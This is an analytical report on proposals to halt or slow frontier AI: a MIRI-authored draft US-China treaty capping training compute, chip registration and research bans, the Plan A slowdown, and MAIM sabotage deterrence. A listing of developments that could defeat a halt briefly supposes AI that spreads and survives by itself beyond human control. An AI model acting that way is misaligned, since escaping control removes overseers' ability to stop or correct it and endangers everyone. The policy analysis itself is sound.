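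### Limits on training

The rules depend on how much compute a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company in the earlier example, with 10,000 H100 chips, would reach it on the third day. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much compute to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. So they chose a compute limit at which they expected models to be harmless, even if the training methods of mid-2025 improved somewhat.

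For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report its code, data and expected compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. Officials could also exempt work such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the ceiling.

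People could keep using the AI they already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from running these models, so the draft only limits how much further training anyone may give them.

### Registering the chips

To enforce a ceiling on training, governments need to know where the chips are. The draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

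Companies would still own their chips. Most large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Anyone moving chips would have to get approval and give two weeks' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. Officials would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

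Registration would start with the largest clusters. Officials would begin monitoring those above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would have two years to find the rest. The two-year deadline conflicts with the draft's Article V, which gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster. Two years seems more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be hard to find.

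If inspectors cannot tell what a declared data centre is computing, its operator would have to switch the chips off. This is a sensible response to immature monitoring technology. Operators would lose the use of their chips whenever inspectors were unsure, so they would have a reason to make inspection easier.

### Why a compute ceiling needs limits on research

Suppose a group tries to evade the ceiling with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, as in the earlier example, the group needs

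10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. Scher and colleagues' own figure is two years, because they assume that the chips work with shorter numbers, which is faster, and reach half their peak speed. Either wait would put most people off.

But suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, the low end of Barnett's range. After three years the group would need 1/27 as much compute, so it could train an equally capable model on the same chips in about 67 days. After a little over four years it would need less than 10²² FLOP and would no longer have to report the run. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold each year, the high end of the range, the group would reach that point in under 14 months.

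Governments could lower the limits to keep up with progress, but not for long. If progress were threefold a year, then after three years they would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100 to keep the wait at five years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the rules would soon cover home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

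The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the monitoring. This includes research on better training methods, training spread across distant chips, and better ways to design or make AI chips. An international office would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular use, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance AI in general.

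Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size could make the thresholds far too high.

Training across distant chips also threatens the thresholds, because it would let people combine many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days if the links between them caused no delay. Real links do slow training, but Barnett notes that AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the slowdown. The draft already counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so such a run would clearly be illegal, but it would be hard to detect. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers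 to look for suspicious traffic, although a skilled group might disguise it.

The limit on further training is easier to break than the ceiling. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. A group could download a model small enough for its chips and exceed the limit without using a declared data centre.

### How the provisions depend on one another

| What the draft restricts | Legal tools | Technical tools | Institutional tools |
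|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ceiling and duty to report | Monitoring of what chips compute | Inspectors who approve runs |
| Existing chips | Duty to declare clusters | Power readings and satellite images | Inspections of suspected sites |
| New chips | Ban on unauthorised sales | Tracking from the factory | Office that approves transfers |
| Research | Ban on certain work | Checks of training code | National agencies, interviews and auditors |
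| Breaches | Authority for sanctions and force | Remote sensing | Council that judges disputes |

The ceiling works only if governments have found nearly all the large clusters, and their register stays accurate only if they track new chips. These measures lose their value if training methods keep improving, so everything else depends on the research ban. The technical tools for enforcing that ban are also the weakest. Inspectors can compare a developer's code with the approved list, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research, but inspectors would see only the code of reported runs.

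For the rest, the draft relies on monitoring people. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. A determined government could keep track of that many people, but monitoring them would reveal much less once AI did most of the research, as Barnett acknowledges.

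### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and every decision would need both countries' approval. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's head could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of covered clusters or the boundaries of banned research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either country could therefore stop the thresholds from falling as training methods improved.

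The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and a government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But here too the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each could also block a formal finding that it was in breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council.

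Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China would rely mainly on their own intelligence services to monitor each other. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. The council would therefore be an authority over everyone else, while the two powers would watch each other much as they do now, but with better information.

A variant of the draft avoids this problem. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two other MIRI researchers, proposes a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, the treaty's other members would elect ten more, and a majority could approve an inspection. A great power that was cheating could not block an inspection alone, but great powers would be much less likely to join a treaty with this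 rule.

When one member suspects another, the accused has five days to explain itself. If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These can go as far as cyberattacks and air strikes on AI hardware, which the draft treats as a last resort after measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans. A state taking such action would have to name its targets and say publicly what would end the operation. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind non-members.

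### States that refuse to join

If only careful countries paused training, less careful ones would take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

In a separate reply to this objection, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could keep outsiders from ever having enough chips. Members would not sell outsiders chips or chipmaking machines, and would monitor any computing time that outsiders rented. The chips outsiders already owned would wear out. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, the team thinks other countries would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

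This is persuasive as long as China takes part. Otherwise, the coalition would face a country with its own growing chip industry. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, complicates matters further because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues would copy the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Countries outside the agreement could undermine the ban even without many chips. A company in a member state could move its research abroad, and a few leading researchers could take their knowledge to a country with no restrictions. The team proposes making it illegal for citizens of member states to assist banned research anywhere, and offering former AI developers paid work on safer subjects. Better methods discovered abroad are a harder problem. The team expects a country with few chips to need many years to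 offset the coalition's advantage, which is plausible if methods improve threefold a year but not if they improve sixtyfold.

Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer ones would also get technical and financial help. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services.

Scher and colleagues also tried to close the gap that North Korea used. A state leaving the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three, and during that time it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This could be enforced against a small country, but it is hard to see who would collect the chips if the United States or China left. As a possible answer, the draft's commentary mentions switches that would let each of these two countries permanently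 disable the other's clusters, but the draft itself does not include them.

### Secret programmes and sudden exits

A state might cheat with hidden chips, or expel the inspectors and use the chips it has declared. To detect hidden chips, the draft combines intelligence, inspections and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s. They do not claim these measures would always succeed. They expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

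If a state openly left the agreement, it could exceed the ceiling on training compute very quickly. By the paper's figures, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the ceiling in under three hours and could complete a training run a hundred times the ceiling in about 12 days. The five days an accused state has to answer a complaint would take up much of that time.

Destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries far more warning, since rebuilding the industry might take ten years or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the useful work that existing AI does, and would rely instead on monitoring and the threat of force. Connecting the chips with slow cables would be an intermediate measure. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so a state would have to rewire its data centres before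 it could break out, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing.

### Freedom of research and abuse of power

Scher and colleagues call banning research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that it is nevertheless unavoidable, because AI improves through better methods as well as more compute, and a rule that limits only one leaves the other unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues' main precedent for banning the publication of AI research is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would affect far more people than the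 nuclear restrictions do. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

The boundary is also vague. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and the technical body could change what is restricted as the field changed. Some flexibility is necessary because a fixed list would not cover new inventions, but researchers could not always know in advance whether a project was legal.

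Critics could add that the draft gives governments powers an authoritarian state would welcome, including tracking scientists and concentrating computing power in a few facilities. Scher and colleagues concede the risk, but reply that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency, and shared control by several countries.

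The draft does not share control among several countries as fully as intended. Amendments take effect once the council's members agree, and other countries can only make recommendations. If Brazil or India joined, the United States and China could later rewrite their obligations, and they could escape those obligations only by giving up their large clusters. The 15-member version would at least give them a vote.

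### What the world would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a ban the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, companies and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. They think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which they describe as a common expert estimate, justifies these losses. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more.

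The argument depends heavily on that probability. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand, or who expects better AI to prevent other disasters, could accept every step of the reasoning and still reject a halt that might last decades. Scher and colleagues argue against relying on resilience instead, because attackers may have the advantage at first even where defence eventually wins.

### Changes that would make the plan unworkable

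Barnett describes 15 developments that could take the option of a halt away from governments, and rates how easily they could be undone.

| Reversing it would be | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer; training a dangerous model; release of its weights; release of AI that can spread and survive by itself |
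| Difficult | Chips that nobody can trace; chip production that nobody can track; training across distant chips; failure of research limits; dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The spread of a training method is harder to reverse than a government's refusal to admit inspectors, because people cannot unlearn the method. Self-spreading AI could be the hardest problem to deal with. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, including shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and doubts that even these would be enough.

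The developments also make one another worse. Hidden chips matter more when training needs fewer of them, and people who rely on AI for work and companionship may oppose any government that tries to restrict AI.

Training methods have probably improved since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. If their efficiency has only tripled each year since August 2025, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in December 2026 would match an August 2025 run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what R1 used. If they have improved faster, the ceiling would already be much too high for its purpose.

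A more serious change concerns the use of existing models, which the draft leaves largely unrestricted because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. METR's November findings on Anthropic suggest that this has changed. Barnett classes a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a directly harmful successor, and some models that companies already sell may be close to meeting that definition. A halt that covered them would also require monitoring inference, even on very small clusters.

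Barnett therefore wants governments to take less demanding steps before they decide on a halt. They could encourage small customers to rent computing time instead of buying chips, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres. They could also allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later.

### Getting to a halt, and out of it

No government has proposed anything like this agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and repeated the point in the conference version they published in July 2026. MIRI replies that many policies seem politically impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. American voters already seem ready for slower AI, but President Trump opposes binding rules.

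The draft includes a gradual route for this reason. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and would begin counting their chips. Next they would open secure lines of communication and notify each other of major training runs, much like the agreement on declarations in the previous section. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways to check compliance only after these steps. Each step would be useful even if the next never came. However, the route could take many years, and Barnett argues that waiting makes the final step harder.

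The draft has no end date, and its articles set no test for lifting the restrictions. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them when researchers have a several-year record of solving AI safety problems and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the first such systems. The council would review the agreement every three years, but because it decides by consensus, either power could prolong the halt indefinitely. A country that believed it would gain most from superintelligence might hesitate to sign on those terms.

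### A supervised slowdown instead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an alternative called Plan A, which would let AI advance slowly under supervision. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and write it as a story. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but governments delay it until 2040.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises the timetable, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause development of new models while people keep using the old ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium. The consortium lets AI reach the level of top human experts by 2035 and holds it there until 2039, while researchers work out how to make AI reliably honest and check that they have succeeded. It gradually allows superintelligence from 2040.

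Plan A gives up much less than the draft. In the story, AI does about 85 per cent of all work by 2035, and the American government pays each citizen around $1 million a year. Those figures deserve little weight, but they explain why Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

The two plans differ most on research. The draft would keep dangerous methods from spreading by banning their publication. Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that no company or country could gain a secret advantage. Openness makes cheating easier to see and power less concentrated. But if Plan A collapsed, many more developers would already know how to build the most advanced systems. If the draft failed, the world would be further from superintelligence than if Plan A did, provided the research ban had worked.

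Both plans need China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, calls a joint regime with China the linchpin of the plan. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander nevertheless thinks a global pause probably won't happen and wants its supporters to prepare for that outcome too. Alexander fears that urging cautious companies and their staff to stop unilaterally would leave the race to others. Mowshowitz answers that people who think they are building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

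Despite its openness, Plan A also has a harsh safeguard. The AI Futures Project wants the world to deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", so that any country that broke the deal would expect to lose its data centres.

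## Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

Governments could threaten to disable each other's data centres without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers are likely to make such threats, and that the threats could restrain a race to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack would have destroyed the attacker too.

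They argue that states would fear a rival that alone possessed superintelligence, because it might build weapons they could not resist or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. These states could not rely on a promise to use the technology peacefully, so they would disable the rival's project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance. The interference would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities and finally to wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down.

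Deterrence is only one part of the strategy. Another is non-proliferation, in which governments would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists through measures such as export controls and better security for model weights. A third is competitiveness, in which a country would strengthen its own position, for example by making AI chips at home instead of depending on Taiwan. The parts can conflict, because the gap between two countries' abilities frightens the weaker one, and effective export controls widen that gap.

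In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney splits the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then sabotage American projects, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. This makes the chance of all three about 25 per cent. The second step counts only if sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, so the first two estimates imply a 42 per cent chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States then backs down.

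### Acting before the weapon exists

Under MAIM, a state would act on a forecast, before its rival had the dangerous capability, whereas a state that relies on nuclear deterrence retaliates only after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. Neither superpower could gain from striking first, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to hit back. MAIM instead makes striking first the normal way to keep order.

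Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list other features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks. Everybody recognises a nuclear attack, can usually tell who launched it, and expects the retaliation to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who was responsible, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent whoever causes the loss. This is a good answer about the loss itself, but they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning. A government cannot respond sensibly to a warning if it doesn't know who sent it, and it might not even realise that a failed training run was sabotage.

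### Why wrecking the project may not deter

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. The penalty in the deterrence inequality is then close to zero, apart from the money wasted on the attempt.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt to build superintelligence costs 10 and success is worth 100. If rivals stop 80 per cent of attempts, the average result is 0.2 × 100 − 10, or a gain of 10. They would have to stop more than 90 per cent to make the average result a loss. If they also did 40 worth of other damage each time they stopped an attempt, the average result at 80 per cent would be 10 − 0.8 × 40, or a loss of 22.

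By threatening to attack more than the AI project, a state could deter its rival even if its ability to sabotage the project were less reliable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, warns that moving from blocking a project to punishing a country brings a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and it might choose safer research methods to avoid the worst attacks. If it refused both talks and inspections, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

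### Seeing what a rival is doing

Governments can sabotage a rival's AI project in time only if they can follow its progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to interpret. The work is also spread over many companies and sites. A government that catches foreign spies in a laboratory cannot tell whether they came to monitor its progress or steal its methods.

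Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, which American officials mistake for a bid for superintelligence. How readily a government would attack on such evidence depends on how much harm it thinks a mistaken attack would bring. If a rival's success would do it 100 units of harm, an attack would certainly work, and retaliation would do 10 units of harm, the government would expect less harm from attacking once it put the chance of a real bid above 10 per cent. It might therefore attack on a suspicion that was probably false. If retaliation would do 60 units of harm, the threshold would rise to 60 per cent. Fear of escalation makes mistaken attacks less likely, but it also makes it easier for a state to proceed with a real bid.

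Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the chance of conflict. They argue that it does so in any race to superintelligence, and that their proposals for inspection and regular talks would reduce the danger. *Against racing to AGI* similarly notes that the risk of escalation rises both under deterrence and in an unrestrained race, so the risk alone does not show which is safer.

Barnett and Scher conclude that the standoff is stable only if governments can see much of each other's AI projects and sabotage them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government observe and disrupt the project. In May 2025, they thought projects were probably easy to observe and sabotage because frontier training needed thousands of chips in one place, but that this could change.

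AI projects may already be getting harder for rivals to watch. Security precautions such as Anthropic's isolated training clusters are sensible, and non-proliferation calls for them too, but they limit what a rival can see. Delaney accepts that supporters of MAIM might have to advise companies against adopting the highest level of security, advice that few governments would want to defend if a criminal group then stole a model.

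### Deciding what is intolerable

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI. A state would cross it if, for example, thousands of AI agents designed the next generation of AI without human researchers.

MIRI objects that waiting until an AI system can do all AI research leaves too little time to respond, since the system might become decisively powerful soon afterwards. Companies also approach full automation gradually, so a rival may never find one step large enough to justify an attack. An earlier line would be hard to draw, because training a model to write better software also makes it more useful for AI research, and developers often improve a model after training it.

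Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Talks could make a vague threshold clearer.

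The comparison with cyberattacks is helpful but incomplete, because an attacker who shuts down a power grid knows the victim will notice and object, while an AI company can cross a vague limit in the course of its ordinary work. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is the kind of gradual change that worried MIRI.

The Chinese government may also see a different danger from the one the theory describes. Gunitsky (2026) notes in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. A government can fear attacks on its power stations without believing that superintelligence would end its independence. Better defences might ease the fear of attacks, but not the fear of losing independence.

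### Stopping a project in time

Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier AI unusually exposed to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. The best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. Protecting all this would take time and money that a company would rather spend on development.

MIRI thinks sabotage would slow a project but probably not end it. Developers can restore a copy of their work saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

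A delay might still be enough, because a setback of six or seven months could remove the American lead without destroying the project. A defender of MAIM similarly argued, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, that the gap between two countries matters more than either one's absolute ability. But after a short setback, the rival would have to repeat the sabotage whenever the leader recovered, and the leader could sabotage the rival in return.

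Dispersed computing would make even that harder. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could eventually train models across many sites or at hidden ones. The same defender replied that a state could threaten any project that began building a large underground data centre, and that countries might agree to keep their computing centralised. The first remedy moves the red line to an earlier stage, from research to construction, and the second is effectively an arms-control agreement.

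Mazarr also argues that a state might be able to prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence first. Attacking early avoids this problem, but the evidence is weakest then.

### Keeping the damage limited

According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The Chinese government might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American officials expected China to make that choice, its threat of sabotage would not restrain them.

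Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree beforehand on the order of escalation, so that nobody mistakes limited interference for the start of a war. The original strategy also recommends building data centres far from cities, to reduce the number of people an attack might kill. The distance would not protect hospitals or businesses that depend on those data centres.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that uncertainty about the critical moment could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Schelling similarly imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither could credibly threaten to burn it down on purpose, but each could frighten the other by making an accident more likely.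 A government that cannot credibly threaten war over a training run may still exert pressure by raising the risk of an accidental one, which makes the threat more believable and the standoff more dangerous.

### If superintelligence would not bring domination

All this matters less if the leader in AI could not dominate other nuclear powers. Fearon argues that it could not, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find and disable almost all of the rival's weapons at once, without having tested the attack realistically. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off networks. Even a far richer state could not safely invade it. Fearon worries more about AI that helps individuals and small groups make weapons of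 mass destruction. The non-proliferation part of the strategy addresses that danger more directly than sabotage does.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected a rival to neutralise its nuclear forces could still attack. Mueller describes three ways to prevent such an attack: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance or rewards.

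Mazarr's proposal combines protection with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress and make their societies harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and does not try to slow AI down. Like Mazarr's proposal, it suits a gradual transition well. It offers less protection against losing control of superintelligence, because hiding and dispersing data centres would make a dangerous project harder to stop.

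Resilience and MAIM therefore require opposite choices about how to build data centres. To a government relying on MAIM, a country that hardened and scattered its facilities to discourage an attack would seem to be preparing to break out.

### What agreed rules and inspectors would add

MIRI suggests drawing the red lines earlier, at things outsiders can observe, such as advanced chip factories or the amount of computing power in one place. This would give rivals more warning than a line at automated research. A lower limit would also cover more harmless work, so countries would want a say in where it was set and how it could change.

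Inspections would reduce mistakes, but threats alone may not persuade states to allow them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a government cannot credibly threaten to act when a rival crosses a line if it needs inspections to detect this. The government could instead threaten something else, such as economic interests unrelated to AI, but that would turn a limited standoff into a broader conflict. An agreement in which both sides open their data centres avoids this problem because each gets access in exchange for giving it.

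In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that states would accept this exchange, because inspectors would see their secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware. This could protect some secrets, but it would not help much if the feared project were a general model that a civilian company was training.

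A crisis channel would be useful when an accident could be mistaken for sabotage. If a fire stopped a large training run, the owner's government could ask its rival about the fire before retaliating. The rival might lie, but a pause of even a few days would give inspectors time to look for the cause. The channel would need technical staff as well as diplomats, and both governments would have to set it up before the crisis.

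A promise not to attack those who comply is just as important, because a country that expects sabotage whatever it does has good reason to hide its work. Barnett and Scher list credible promises of non-aggression and ways to share AI's benefits among the things that might help states move from threats to a verified agreement. The leading country would also have to reassure others about what it would do with superintelligence, and its promises might stop being credible once nobody could punish it for breaking them. Delaney suggests training the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block the creation of any successor without that rule. Other countries would still need a way to confirm that the AI had the rule and that it worked.

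### Force behind a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think treaties fail without the threat of force, and Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as "scaffolding" for agreements that states can enforce. Some advocates of a ban also accept force. MIRI recalls that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to uphold a moratorium. The draft ban by Scher and colleagues permits attacks on AI hardware as a last resort.

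A treaty would make force more predictable. It could define the breach, require evidence, give the accused time to answer and limit any attack to the offending project. It could also make an attack easier to justify. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, but many governments would reject that claim if the attacker alone had judged the evidence. The United States, China and Russia could each veto a Security Council resolution approving force.

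*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement to punish any defector by more than it gained, which would reinforce other treaties without new machinery. A state with superintelligence might be too powerful to punish, but Manheim answers that the future AI would also learn from the agreement what the world wanted done about the breach. That would help only if the AI cared about it and the developer had not trained the AI to ignore the agreement.

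A threat of force is most believable against a weaker country with a few large data centres and no nuclear weapons. Against the United States or China, the other treaty members would probably first restart their own programmes, which is the threat in Gan's model, and perhaps covertly delay their rival's while they caught up. The switches mentioned in the commentary on the draft ban would let each power disable the other's declared clusters without bombing them. But both would have to install the switches before a dispute and trust that nobody else could use them, and a hidden cluster would not have one.
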